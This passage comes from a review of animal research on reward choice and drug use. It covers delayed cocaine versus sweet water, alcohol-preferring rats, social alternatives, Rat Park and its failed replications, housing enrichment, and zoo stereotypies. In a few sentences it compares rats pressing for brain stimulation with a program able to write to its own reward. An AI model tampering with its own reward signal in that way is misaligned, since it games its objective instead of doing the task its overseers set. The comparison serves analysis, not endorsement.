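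Nobody can make intravenous cocaine act instantly, so the researchers added the same delay to both rewards. The reasoning depends on how animals discount the future. A common model gives a reward of size *A* that arrives after *D* seconds the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose cocaine has size 4 and takes 40 seconds, sweet water has size 1 and takes none, and *k* is 0.1. Cocaine is then worth 4/5, or 0.8, and the rat takes the sweet water, worth 1. Add 60 seconds to both, and cocaine is worth 4/11, or 0.36, while sweet water is worth 1/7, or 0.14. The rat should now switch. (The numbers are invented.) If cocaine were the smaller reward, no added delay would make the rat switch.

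At first, none of the 22 rats preferred cocaine. Three stopped making enough choices at the longer delays. Of the other 19, 13 preferred cocaine when the researchers added a minute's delay to both rewards, four were indifferent and two still slightly preferred sweet water. For most rats, then, cocaine was the larger reward, and they had not preferred it at first because it took longer to act.

A rat pressing for current doesn't have to wait, so sweet water would lose much of its advantage. The researchers predicted that mice would choose light stimulation of their dopamine neurons over a sweet reward. That would match Conover and Shizgal's rats, which gave up sugar once the current was strong enough. A program that can write to its own reward doesn't have to wait either. The discount factor in a standard reinforcement learner also wouldn't reverse its preference as the rats' preference reversed,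 because adding the same delay to both rewards multiplies their values by the same amount.

A second dispute concerns the rat's state when it chooses. The ten-minute gaps in these experiments let each dose wear off. According to the Oxford University Press account, Vandaele and colleagues found in 2016 that rats under the influence of cocaine, which suppresses appetite, kept taking cocaine, while rats under the influence of heroin, which increases appetite, switched to saccharin more readily. *Pre-trial cocaine biases choice toward cocaine through suppression of the nondrug option* attributes the continued cocaine taking to a loss of interest in the sweet water rather than a greater appetite for the drug. Lenoir and colleagues had found that rats switched to saccharin even after an hour of unlimited cocaine, but their choices were also ten minutes apart, so only the first came straight after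 the binge.

Preferences can also change with experience. *HIV-1 proteins dysregulate motivational processes and dopamine circuitry* describes rats that at first chose sucrose over cocaine by more than two to one. Within seven days they favoured cocaine by the same margin, and they returned to sucrose when salt water replaced the drug. Some of these rats carried genes from HIV, so the speed of the change may not be typical. The result is still evidence against the idea that rats form a lasting preference on the second day.

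Habit may partly explain why some rats keep choosing the sweet option. Kearns describes experiments in which rats kept choosing saccharin over cocaine even after Vandaele and colleagues let them drink all the saccharin they wanted, or paired it with a drug that made them ill. Other rats had free water before and during the session, yet still pressed the lever for water and often didn't drink it. They readily took cocaine when it was the only option. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* compares how long rats took to respond when one lever was available and when two were, and concludes that they weighed the options after limited training but not after more training.

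A rat like this resembles a trained program with frozen parameters. It avoids the drug because of what it learned earlier, even though the alternative no longer offers it anything. Such a habit could keep an animal off the drug for a while after the alternative has lost its value, but a habit formed on the drug lever would presumably keep the animal choosing the drug in the same way.

### The minority that takes the drug

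Across the Bordeaux laboratory's pooled cocaine experiments, about one rat in ten preferred the drug. Cantin and colleagues found that even among the heaviest past users, under 15 per cent preferred cocaine, and these included hungry rats that could have had real sugar instead. Heavy use did not significantly raise the share, so the preference may be a trait that a few rats have from the start.

Augier, Barbier and colleagues (2018), in *A molecular mechanism for choosing alcohol over an alternative reward*, found a similar minority with alcohol. Their rats learned to press for alcohol and were then given a choice between alcohol and saccharin. In the first batch, four rats (12.5 per cent) kept choosing alcohol. Markus Heilig, who led the work, told Scientific American that the proportion was still very stable 600 animals later. The rats that chose alcohol continued to do so when it came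 with a foot shock, and *Developing neuroscience-based treatments for alcohol addiction* adds that they would work harder for it.

Augier and colleagues found that the alcohol-choosing rats made less GAT-3 in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and motivation. GAT-3 is a protein that clears an inhibitory signalling chemical from the space around neurons. When the researchers reduced GAT-3 in rats that had preferred saccharin, those rats switched to alcohol. The saccharin was as sweet and as easy to get as before, so its quality alone could not have determined the rats' choice.

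The 15 per cent figure doesn't hold for all rats. *Baclofen decreases compulsive alcohol drinking in rats* describes 47 rats of another strain that had intermittent access to alcohol for three weeks. The researchers then made the alcohol bitter in one test and offered saccharin beside it in another. An algorithm placed 23 of the rats in a group that kept drinking heavily in both tests. In the saccharin test, though, those rats could drink from either bottle, whereas Augier's had to give up one reward to get the other, so they might not have chosen alcohol if it had meant giving up saccharin.

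### Another rat behind the door

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro and colleagues replaced the sweet water with company. One lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. Even rats that had taken methamphetamine for many days and met the researchers' criteria for addiction did so. This preference did not depend on the dose, the rat's sex or whether it normally lived alone, but it weakened when the researchers delayed the company or punished the rat for choosing it.

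The choice also affected later drug seeking. Rats often seek a drug more strongly after some weeks without it. To measure this, the researchers counted presses for methamphetamine in a half-hour test on days 1, 15 and 45 of abstinence. Rats that had simply lost access pressed significantly more on the two later days than on the first. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no significant rise. An alternative reward may therefore limit later craving for a drug as well as occupy an animal while it is available, but nobody has shown the same for an electrode.

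Animals do not prefer company to drugs under every procedure. In *Differences in social interaction- vs. cocaine reward in mouse vs. rat*, rats met a companion in one compartment and received cocaine in another. When they could later move freely between the compartments, they spent about as long in each. They were choosing between places they associated with the two rewards, and they received neither reward after choosing.

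Alcohol is a much clearer exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats chose alcohol over company almost every time, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger, however long the meeting lasted, and whether or not the choosing rat lived alone. Marchant and colleagues independently got a similar result. Kearns reports that their rats chose alcohol about 80 per cent of the time when each reward took one press. The rats chose the two equally often only when alcohol required 24 presses and company still required one.

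Nobody yet knows why alcohol differs. Speed can't be the reason, because these rats drank the alcohol, and drugs generally reach the brain more slowly when drunk than when injected into a vein. The delay explanation therefore fits the choice between cocaine and sweet water better than it fits choice experiments in general.

*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) connects company more directly with self-stimulation. It reports that rats will press a lever to reach young rats. The researchers identified neurons that became active during this contact and found that rats would also work to have those neurons stimulated, so the same neurons can support either a natural reward or a direct one. Contact with the young rats reduced drug seeking in relapse tests.

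### Alternatives that replace a drug and alternatives that go with it

An alternative can be attractive without replacing the drug. Two rewards are *substitutes* if an animal turns to one when the other takes more work to get, as Green and Rachlin's rats did with electrical brain stimulation and food. They are *complements* if the animal wants them together, as people want pasta with sauce. When one of two complements takes more work to get, the animal devotes a larger share of its work to it to keep the same mixture. *Independent* rewards have little effect on each other.

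Kearns brings together experiments from 2024 that tested cocaine and heroin against the same three alternatives. One alternative was a break from a task in which the rat had to keep responding to avoid shocks.

| Alternative | With cocaine | With heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Company of another rat | substitute | independent |
| Saccharin | independent | complement |
| Pause in shock avoidance | complement | partial substitute |

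One rat kept taking cocaine and pauses in almost the same proportion while the relative work required for each changed fourfold. Kearns suggests that cocaine and company both provide arousal, while heroin and a pause both provide relief. Kearns, Bird and colleagues then confirmed in *Demand for heroin in rats* (2025) that rats valued heroin less when they could also work for a pause. A replacement for a drug apparently has to provide something the drug provides, so not just any pleasant activity would be enough. An activity that complements the drug might even make the drug more attractive.

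The number of choices an animal gets also affects the outcome. In 1980 Elsmore and colleagues gave baboons all their food and heroin through the same series of choices. With two minutes between choices, the baboons chose each about 80 times a day. As the gap grew to twelve minutes, they cut heroin sharply and food only a little. Aigner and Balster's monkeys, with an even longer gap, did the opposite with cocaine. The two studies used different species and different drugs, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Kearns thinks scarce choices may also help explain why Venniro's rats strongly preferred company to heroin, since they had only about 15 choices in a session.

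Access to saccharin after a session also affects what rats choose during it, but later access to heroin does not. Gunawan and colleagues let rats choose between heroin and saccharin. When they cut the number of choices per session from 540 to 18, the share that went to saccharin rose from about 30 per cent to 70. In another group that could get more saccharin after the session, the share that went to heroin rose from about 4 per cent to 40. That makes sense, since those rats lost nothing by waiting for the saccharin. By the same logic, a supply of heroin after the session should have made rats choose less heroin during it, but it had no such effect, and neither did extra cocaine or heroin in monkeys. Kearns suggests that animals evolved to plan around future food but respond to a drug according to how they feel at the time. This fits Shizgal's suspicion that a rat cannot learn that brain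 stimulation is scarce.

### Working for a view, and for food that is free

Animals also work for things that meet no obvious bodily need. In the 1950s George Kish found that mice would press a bar to turn on a dim light, and Robert Butler found that monkeys shut in a box would learn to tell colours apart to get a look outside.

Animals will even work for food they could have for free. Jensen first described this in rats in the 1960s, and researchers now call it contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists reports from animals as different as grizzly bears, starlings and Siamese fighting fish. In a typical test, an animal with a full bowl of food still gets part of its meal from a nearby lever or puzzle that yields the same food. It passes up the easier route to a reward, as a designer would want a program to do when it could tamper with its own reward.

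The usual explanation is that the animal is gathering information, since one that keeps checking other sources will know where to go when the bowl is empty. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites a test of this idea in gerbils, which preferred the harder-to-reach source when the food was hidden but took the easy one when they could see both supplies. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has a related reason to neglect its delusion box. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* mentions another explanation, that animals find it rewarding to control their surroundings, but this would predict the gerbils' change of preference less well.

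*Food Grinding Behavior* reports that food deprivation reduces contrafreeloading, as the information account predicts, because a hungry animal needs to spend its time eating rather than gathering information. The hungry rats in the electrode experiments were therefore less likely to show an interest in exploring than fed rats would have been.

Not all species choose to work for food when free food is available. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that cats would rather not work, and *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* found that dogs were willing to work but did not prefer earned food to free food. Habit also complicates the positive results, because a rat that has spent weeks pressing for food may press out of habit beside a full bowl, as Vandaele's rats did for water they did not drink.

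In all these tests the free food and the earned food are the same, so even a mild interest in exploring can determine which the animal chooses. A drug or an electrode offers a much larger reward for the easier option. An object also stops being new once the animal has examined it, so an experimenter would have to keep replacing the objects for novelty to compete with cocaine day after day.

A strong appetite for novelty may even signal a higher risk of drug-taking and relapse. Gancarz, Hagarty and colleagues (2023), in *Operant novelty seeking predicts cue-induced reinstatement following cocaine but not water reinforcement*, measured how much male rats would work for new sensations. Those that worked harder were more likely to start pressing again when signals that had accompanied cocaine returned. Rats that had worked for water showed no such link. The trait also predicts which rats will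 learn to take drugs in the first place, perhaps because curious rats are quicker to try new things, including drugs.

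## Housing experiments: does a richer cage reduce compulsive reward-taking?

Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University changed where the rats lived, whereas the choice experiments offered an alternative alongside the drug during a session. In three papers from 1978 to 1981, they compared rats in ordinary single cages with rats in a large shared enclosure they called Rat Park, and found that the caged rats drank far more morphine.

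Like most of the housing experiments that followed, these measured how much of a drug the animals took. Intake is weaker evidence about compulsion than a test of whether animals will endure shocks or miss meals to get the drug.

### Rat Park

Rat Park was an open-topped plywood box with a floor area of 8.8 square metres, about 200 times that of a standard cage. It held a colony of 16 to 22 rats of both sexes, with cedar shavings on the floor and boxes and empty cans to hide in. Each caged rat lived alone in a space 18 by 25 centimetres and could not see its neighbours.

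The researchers weighed the caged rats' bottles every day. To track how much each rat drank in the colony, they put the fluids at the end of a tunnel just wide enough for one adult. Each time a rat lifted its head from the drinking well, a dispenser released another drop. A camera filmed the dye mark on the rat's back and a counter showing how many drops the previous visitor had taken.

In the 1978 experiment, the researchers made the rats dependent before comparing their choices. Ten rats lived in cages and 22 in the colony. For 57 days they had only a morphine solution to drink, except on four days when they could have water instead. Gage and Sumnall report in *Rat Park* that the colony rats drank more morphine during this period, averaging 18.6 mg per rat against 13.3 mg for the caged rats, so lack of exposure can't explain their later choices.

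The researchers then repeated a three-day cycle of no fluid, then only morphine solution, then only water, meant to teach the rats that morphine relieves withdrawal. Peele (1985) reports in *Adult, Infant, and Animal Addiction* that on the four choice days, caged rats drank about eight times as much morphine solution as colony rats. The caged rats' intake rose over those days, while the colony rats' intake fell slightly. The caged rats still drank more when tested two weeks and five weeks after the researchers withdrew the morphine. But the groups were very small. Deaths had left only two caged females, and these two drank the most.

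The 1979 experiment used 36 rats that had never had morphine, with nine of each sex in each type of housing. The rats could always choose between water and a morphine solution, which the researchers made more palatable every five days by adding sugar or reducing the morphine. Neither group drank much of the solution while it was bitter. Once it contained 10 per cent sugar, the caged rats drank much more of it than the colony rats.

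These experiments could not show whether a rat's early housing or its current housing made the difference. To separate the two, Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues (1981), in *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine*, raised 16 males and 16 females in cages or in the colony, then moved half of each group to the other housing at 65 days old. Testing began about two weeks later. The averages below come from the daily figures they printed for the four males in each of the resulting groups, when the sugar solution contained 0.3 mg of morphine per millilitre.

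| Home until day 65 | Home from day 65 | Morphine per day (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Colony | Colony | 2 |
| Cage | Colony | 15 |
| Cage | Cage | 41 |
| Colony | Cage | 58 |

In the Rat Park experiment, male rats living in cages during the test drank about six times as much morphine as males living in the colony. Their earlier housing had no significant effect overall. However, at the weakest morphine concentration, colony males raised in cages drank significantly more than those raised in the colony, so early isolation may have had some lasting effect. The results for females were similar but less conclusive.

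The males that had lost the colony drank the most in this phase, but there were only four of them, and which caged group drank more depended on the measure Alexander and colleagues used. The result is therefore weak evidence that losing a rich environment is worse than never having had one.

Alexander and colleagues also reported a nineteenfold difference among males at a slightly higher concentration, but faulty equipment had destroyed three of the five days of data for that concentration, so the sixfold figure is more reliable. Colony rats, especially those that had grown up in cages, drank more as each five-day phase went on, and the researchers acknowledged that longer exposure might have reduced the difference.

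Gage and Sumnall mainly criticize the researchers for measuring drinking differently in the two kinds of housing. If the researchers underestimated leaks from the cage bottles, for example, the caged rats would have appeared to drink more than they did. But that error should also have affected the measurements for plain sugar water, and the groups drank similar amounts of it in 1981. Other problems are harder to dismiss. Pregnancy could have changed what colony females drank, and dominant rats could have kept others out of the tunnel. All the colony rats in an experiment also shared one enclosure, so anything peculiar to that group could have affected them all.

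It's also doubtful that the rats in the sugar experiments wanted morphine at all. Rats that are not dependent on opiates avoid opiate solutions unless sugar makes them attractive, even when they live alone. Taste is only part of the reason. Alexander and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats preferred a quinine solution to an equally bitter solution of methadone, another opiate. When the researchers blocked methadone's effects with a second drug, the rats drank equal amounts of both solutions.

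The caged rats may therefore have been more willing to put up with morphine to get the sugar. A rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation, by contrast, wants the stimulation itself. The 1978 experiment is a closer match to brain stimulation because its rats were dependent and drank morphine without sugar, but it also had the smallest caged group.

### Failed replications

Bruce Petrie repeated the sugar experiment twice as a doctoral student in Alexander's department, and Alexander sat on his thesis committee. *Failure to Replicate an Environmental Effect of Morphine Hydrochloride Consumption* (Petrie, 1985) was the thesis. Petrie published the results in a journal eleven years later, as *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption* (Petrie, 1996).

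Each experiment had ten males and ten females in each type of housing. In one, a computer weighed what each colony rat drank. In the other, Petrie weighed the colony's shared containers, in case the automated equipment had distorted the results. The figures are average grams of the morphine and sugar solution drunk per rat per day.

| Morphine (mg per ml) | Automated: caged | Automated: colony | Containers: caged | Containers: colony |
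|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 15.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.125 | 30.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 33.1 |

With the automated system, the only significant difference in this table was that colony rats drank more at the strongest concentration. With the shared containers, caged rats drank more at the three weaker concentrations, as in Rat Park, but the gap was much smaller than in 1981. Petrie could not test those differences statistically because there were no figures for individual colony rats. The first experiment therefore contradicted Rat Park, while the second is compatible with a weak version of the effect.

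The colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's had, but the caged rats drank much less than Alexander's caged rats. Petrie suspected a genetic change, because the supplier had replaced its breeding stock in November 1979, a few months after Alexander's team finished collecting data for the 1981 paper. Other Canadian researchers had found that rats from the new stock drank less alcohol. But Petrie did not test the old and new stocks side by side, so this remains a plausible guess.

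Peele's account gives it some support. Alexander's laboratory also failed to find the effect with etonitazene, a tasteless opiate, and then failed twice more with morphine. It later reproduced the 1978 result in a different strain, Sprague-Dawley rats. Housing probably did change morphine drinking in some of these experiments, but not consistently enough to support a general statement about rats.

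These failures have had little effect on Rat Park's reputation. Gibson recounts in *The Cage of Modernity* (2026) that the research ended in the early 1980s for lack of funding and became famous only after the journalist Lauren Slater gave it a chapter in a 2004 book on great psychological experiments. The claim in some popular versions that the rats in Rat Park took no morphine is false.

### Company, space and objects

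Rat Park changed the rats' company, space and objects at once. Alexander's laboratory tried to separate the effects of these changes in experiments that Peele describes. Rats caged in twos or fours each drank as much morphine as rats caged alone. Pairs in pens five feet square drank less than single rats in either pens or cages, which suggested that rats needed both space and a companion to drink less.

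In a follow-up, rats in pens drank less morphine whether or not they had a companion, and pairs in ordinary cages drank more than single rats. The housing groups also differed in how much bitter quinine solution they drank before receiving any morphine, so the pens may have reduced morphine drinking partly by changing the rats' tolerance of bitter drinks.

Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989), in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, avoided the problem of taste by delivering drugs into a vein. Male rats lived either alone or in groups of ten in a larger cage. Each rat spent two hours a day, five days a week, alone in a small box with a lever. The groups differed in their housing but had equally little to do while taking the drug.

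In the first week, 63 per cent of the isolated rats took heroin more often than rats normally press for salt water, compared with 35 per cent of the grouped rats. The isolated rats also took more heroin in weeks two to four. By week five the two groups took similar amounts, and the percentages had risen to 91 for the isolated rats and 82 for the grouped rats, so group housing delayed the heroin habit but did not prevent it. With cocaine, Bozarth and colleagues found no significant difference at any stage.

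Gage and Sumnall say this paper found that isolated rats learned to press for cocaine and social rats did not do so consistently. That is very different from Bozarth and colleagues' cocaine result. Gage and Sumnall call it a 1987 study, so they may have had another experiment in mind.

New objects in the cage can reduce drug-taking even in rats that live alone. In *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement*, Higginbotham, Dearman and colleagues (2026) housed every rat alone and gave some of them a changing set of new objects, starting at least three days before they could take fentanyl. The objects did not affect how readily the rats learned to take the drug, but they reduced intake once the habit was established. Enriched rats of both sexes were also less likely to resume seeking fentanyl after stress.

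Extreme isolation can increase drug-taking. Animals do not readily give themselves hallucinogens in ordinary laboratory conditions, but Peele cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys repeatedly took the hallucinogen DMT after several days in sensory isolation chambers. This is a reason to ask whether enrichment experiments measure the benefit of a good cage or the harm of a bad one.

### A richer upbringing and a plain test box

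The most common design since Rat Park compares two extremes, enriched and isolated housing. *Transcriptomics of Environmental Enrichment Reveals a Role for Retinoic Acid Signaling* describes enriched rats as living in groups with plastic toys that staff change and rearrange every day, and isolated rats as living alone and undisturbed. Earlier work with this design found that enriched rats sought or took less cocaine while learning to press for it, once they pressed regularly, after the supply stopped, and when something prompted them to start again.

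The same holds for amphetamine. *Sex Differences in Behavioral Dyscontrol* reports that rats raised with cagemates and toys took less of the drug as adults than isolated rats, and gave up sooner when each dose required more presses. Giving up sooner makes it less likely that the enriched rats simply needed fewer doses to get the same effect.

Comparing only enriched and isolated rats can't show whether enrichment lowers drug-taking, isolation raises it, or both. A middle group, with a few rats sharing a standard cage without toys, can help separate these effects. *Fischer 344 and Lewis Rat Strains as a Model of Genetic Vulnerability* describes an experiment by Meyer and Bardo that included such a group. In both strains tested, enriched rats took less amphetamine than the middle group and isolated rats took more, so both enrichment and isolation contributed. The strains differed from each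 other only when raised in standard groups, so whether a researcher finds a genetic difference could depend on how the rats were housed.

Dose size also matters. Zentall (2021), in *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition*, reports that enrichment makes rats less sensitive to amphetamine as a reward, especially at low doses. *Early environmental enrichment and impoverishment differentially affect addiction-related behavioral traits* found that enriched and isolated rats took similar amounts of cocaine, and cites studies by Bardo, Green and their colleagues that also found no difference at a similar dose. However, its rats were limited to 60 doses a session, which may have hidden a difference among the heaviest users.

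None of these experiments used an electrode. If brain stimulation follows the same pattern, a richer upbringing should reduce pressing for a weak current but have little effect on pressing for a strong one. Offering sugar as an alternative had the same effect on Conover and Shizgal's rats.

Enrichment may sometimes increase drug use. Gage and Sumnall cite a 1976 experiment in which rats raised in a rich environment drank more cocaine solution than rats raised in a poor one, but the same amount of morphine. Ishiwari, King and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation*, note reports of greater anxiety and alcohol intake after enrichment. An average across these studies would be hard to interpret because the studies changed different things. Ratuski and Weary (2022), in *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed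 in Laboratories*, looked at existing reviews and found no agreement on what counts as enrichment or what it should achieve.

### Enrichment after the habit has formed

Enriched housing can help animals even after they have been exposed to a drug. *Environmental Enrichment Modulates Drug Addiction and Binge-Like Consumption of Highly Rewarding Substances* describes work by Solinas and colleagues with adult mice that had already received cocaine. After such mice lose their preference for the place where they received the drug, another dose can revive it, but enrichment protected them against this. In *Environmental enrichment during forced abstinence from cocaine self-administration opposes gene network expression*, Powell, Vannan and colleagues (2020) found that male rats sought cocaine less if they had spent 21 days of abstinence in enriched housing.

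In these experiments, the animals received enrichment after the drug-taking and before the test, so it did not give them an alternative activity during the test.

Grimm, Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Brief Exposure to Novel or Enriched Environments Reduces Sucrose Cue-Reactivity and Consumption*, asked how much enrichment an animal needs and which part of it works. They trained 179 male rats, all housed alone, to press a lever for sugar water, with a tone and a light accompanying each delivery. After ten daily sessions they took the sugar away and moved some of the rats into one of four kinds of housing:

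- a four-level cage with toys and two other rats
- the same kind of cage with toys but no other rats
- a double-sized cage with one other rat and no toys
- a different plain cage, alone

Some rats spent 22 hours in enriched cages and others spent 29 days. Grimm and colleagues counted how often each rat pressed a lever for the tone and light alone, with no sugar. Rats that had stayed in their usual cages pressed more after a month without sugar than after a day, as happens with drugs.

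On the first day after training, one night in any of the four kinds of alternative housing sharply reduced pressing compared with the usual cage, even when the alternative was just a different plain cage. After a month, one night in the toy cage still reduced pressing about as much as 29 days there, and having other rats in it made no significant difference. Housing with a companion but no toys had a weaker effect, which was not significant after a month.

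Tiredness may be part of the explanation. On the first day, the rats that had spent the night with toys and company moved about a third as much in the test box as the control rats. They also hardly touched a second lever that had never done anything. Their interest in the sugar signal had fallen along with their general activity. But tiredness probably doesn't explain everything, since these rats also pressed less for real sugar the next day, after a night back in their usual cages.

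The benefit did not last. Rats that had one enriched night at the start and then spent a month in their usual cages pressed about as much as rats that had never left theirs, so losing the toys did not leave them worse off than the controls. But one night may be too short for the loss to matter, and rats that had lived in the large cage for months might react differently.

A rat might not need to live in an enriched cage all the time to benefit from it. Rojas-Carvajal, Sequeira-Cordero and Brenes (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Effects of Restricted and Unpredictable Environmental Enrichment in Rats*, gave one group of rats access to an enriched cage for only half of a 30-day period, at unpredictable times. These rats got used to an unfamiliar arena just as well as rats that had lived in the enriched cage throughout. The experiment did not involve drugs.

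### Why a better cage might help

One explanation is that isolation is stressful and drugs relieve the stress. Opiates are the most likely to do this, because the brain's own opioids help regulate distress at separation, and morphine quiets the distress cries of isolated animals. That would explain why Bozarth and colleagues found an effect of company on heroin use but not on cocaine use. But it can't explain the cocaine and amphetamine results in enriched rats, or the effect of toys on rats that live alone.

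Stress may also matter regardless of the type of drug. *Overexpression of DeltaFosB in nucleus accumbens mimics the protective addiction phenotype* examined ΔFosB, a protein that helps regulate reward. Enriched rats had more of it than isolated rats in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Repeated stress raised the level only in isolated rats. When the researchers made ordinary pair-housed rats produce extra ΔFosB there, the rats showed the same kind of protection against cocaine as enriched rats. This is stronger evidence of causation than a difference in protein levels alone, but it conflicts with earlier work in which mice with extra ΔFosB were more sensitive to cocaine.

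Enriched rats inject less even though the evidence suggests that their dopamine response is stronger, which counts against the simpler explanation that a weaker response reduces their drug-taking. Zentall reports that amphetamine releases more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of enriched rats than in rats from normal housing. *Environmental enrichment alters protein expression as well as the proteomic response* adds that stimulants make enriched rats more active than isolated ones, and that enriched rats form stronger preferences for places where they have received the drugs.

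Enrichment has had inconsistent effects on place preference. Solinas and colleagues found that it weakened the preference in mice, but Ishiwari and colleagues found that it had no effect on rats' preference for a cue associated with cocaine. The rat study compared 64 enriched males with 200 that lived in pairs, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of effect, although the enriched rats came from only four cages.

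Enriched animals may also be better at resisting impulses. Zentall describes pigeons that chose between two keys. One delivered food on 75 per cent of trials, while the other delivered it on 50 per cent but immediately showed a signal indicating whether food was coming. Pigeons in standard cages soon strongly preferred the 50 per cent key. Pigeons that spent four hours after each session in a large cage with other birds chose the 75 per cent key for many sessions before switching. Enrichment delayed the poorer choice but did not prevent it, as with heroin in the grouped rats.

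Ishiwari and colleagues found that self-control is not a single trait. Compared with rats in standard housing, rats in enriched housing made fewer premature responses in a reaction-time test, but delayed rewards lost value for them more quickly in a foraging task.

Greater patience would not always protect an animal. In the earlier invented example, the rat valued slow-acting cocaine at 0.8, so it took the immediate sweet water, worth 1. If its impatience *k* were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the cocaine would be worth about 1.33, and the rat should take the drug. Patience helps when the harmful reward comes sooner than the alternative, as it does with an electrode.

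Enrichment could also work by satisfying an animal's appetite for novelty. Ishiwari and colleagues found that enriched rats explored an unfamiliar chamber less and poked their noses into a hole much less often to turn on a light. Gancarz and colleagues had linked a strong appetite for novelty to relapse, so a rat that gets plenty of novelty in its home cage might be at lower risk. This would fit the findings that toys worked without company and that one night in a merely different cage had an effect. But Ishiwari and colleagues also found that enriched rats were more attracted to signals for food, a tendency that researchers associate with stronger responses to drugs.

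Exercise is difficult to rule out as an explanation. Ishiwari and colleagues' enriched cage contained running wheels, and even an enriched cage without a wheel gives a rat more to climb. Sex also complicates the findings, because many of these experiments used only males, and where Alexander's team used both sexes, the differences between them varied across experiments.

Alexander and colleagues explained Rat Park by proposing that morphine interferes with nest building, mating and fighting, which a rat can do only in a colony. In their earlier work, colony rats that had to drink morphine fought and mated less. Zentall proposes more generally that a drug is worth less to an animal that has many other activities, without any lasting change in its brain. This fits the 1981 finding that current housing had a large effect. It fits less well with experiments in which every rat takes the drug alone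 in the same bare box, because an enriched rat has no more to do there than an isolated one. The explanation would cover those results only if a rat's home housing changed how much it values the drug elsewhere.

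## Observations of captive animals, wild mice and human patients

Researchers have also observed zoo animals, wild mice and people with brain implants, whose lives offer more than a test box does and whose habits may last for years. These observations can show what an individual neglects over months of ordinary life. They are less useful for explaining why, because researchers did not assign most of these subjects to their surroundings, and a better setting often brings other changes, such as different company or a higher price for a drug.

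### Stereotypies in captive animals

Many captive animals develop stereotypies, which are repeated, unvarying movements with no apparent function. Carnivores pace, pigs bite the bars of their pens and some marine mammals swim in circles. Mason, Clubb and colleagues (2007) estimated in *Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?* that at least 10,000 captive wild animals worldwide have stereotypies.

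A rat's lever pressing produces a reward, but a bear's pacing may not, though both animals repeat an action that does them no visible good in a place with little else to do. Mason and colleagues attribute stereotypies such as pacing mainly to frustration, brain dysfunction or both. A frustrated animal wants to do something the cage prevents, such as roaming, and pacing may bring some relief, which would be a kind of reward. An animal with brain dysfunction may struggle to stop one movement and start another, and could pace for hours without gaining anything. Experimenters showed that rats were pressing for the current by switching it off, but they can't do the same with whatever a bear gets from pacing.

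Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, found that carnivores with large ranges in the wild pace more in captivity, and lose more of their young, than those with smaller ranges. The Associated Press (2003) reports that Clubb and Mason compiled data on 35 species and more than 500 zoos from over 1,000 articles. Polar bears did worst, spending 25 per cent of their time pacing and losing 65 per cent of their infants. A typical enclosure was about a millionth the size of a polar bear's natural range. Grizzly bears, close relatives with smaller ranges, paced less.

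In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) examined eight features that go with a large range, including energy needs and contact with other animals. They used data on pacing from 456 animals of 27 species and traced the problems to an itinerant way of life. A wide-ranging animal such as a polar bear may therefore need new places to go more than it needs extra space. A comparison between species can't test that, but it does suggest that the same enclosure can be enriching for one animal but not for another.

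### Why pacing can outlast a poor cage

Enrichment often reduces stereotypies in zoo animals. Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005), in *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals*, reviewed the published trials and found a significant reduction about 53 per cent of the time. Some of the other 47 per cent may still have worked, since a zoo may have only two or three animals of a species, and a real improvement in so few can easily miss statistical significance. But a significant reduction can leave an animal pacing for much of the day, and zoos may be less inclined to publish trials that didn't work. The figure also combines different types of enrichment, groups of animals and forms of stereotypy, which Shyne (2006), in *Meta‐analytic review of the effects of enrichment on stereotypic behavior*, treats as separate questions.

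One reason for the failures may be that the animal learned its routine before the enclosure improved. In *Models of conditioned reinforcement and abnormal behaviour in captive animals*, Vinken, Lidfors and colleagues (2023) used a simulated animal, a simple reinforcement learner, to show how this could happen. Its enclosure has two locations, and food worth 20 units arrives at location 0 every 50 time steps. At each step the animal either stays or moves. Each move subtracts 0.05 units and does nothing to bring the food.

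Each action has a level of support, which is the sum of what the animal remembers about its results, an inborn tendency to perform it and the animal's current motivation. The probability of moving is its share of the total:

$$\Pr(\text{move}) = \frac{\text{support for moving}}{\text{support for moving} + \text{support for staying}}.$$

For example, if moving has a support of 3 and staying has a support of 1, the animal moves three-quarters of the time. Vinken and colleagues gave the animal an inborn tendency to move, as a hungry predator might have.

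The animal also learns through conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself, like the click a dog trainer makes before giving a treat. Because the animal keeps moving, it is often at location 1 shortly before it returns to location 0 and finds food. Going to location 1 therefore becomes rewarding even though it never contains food, and the animal ends up shuttling back and forth between the two locations.

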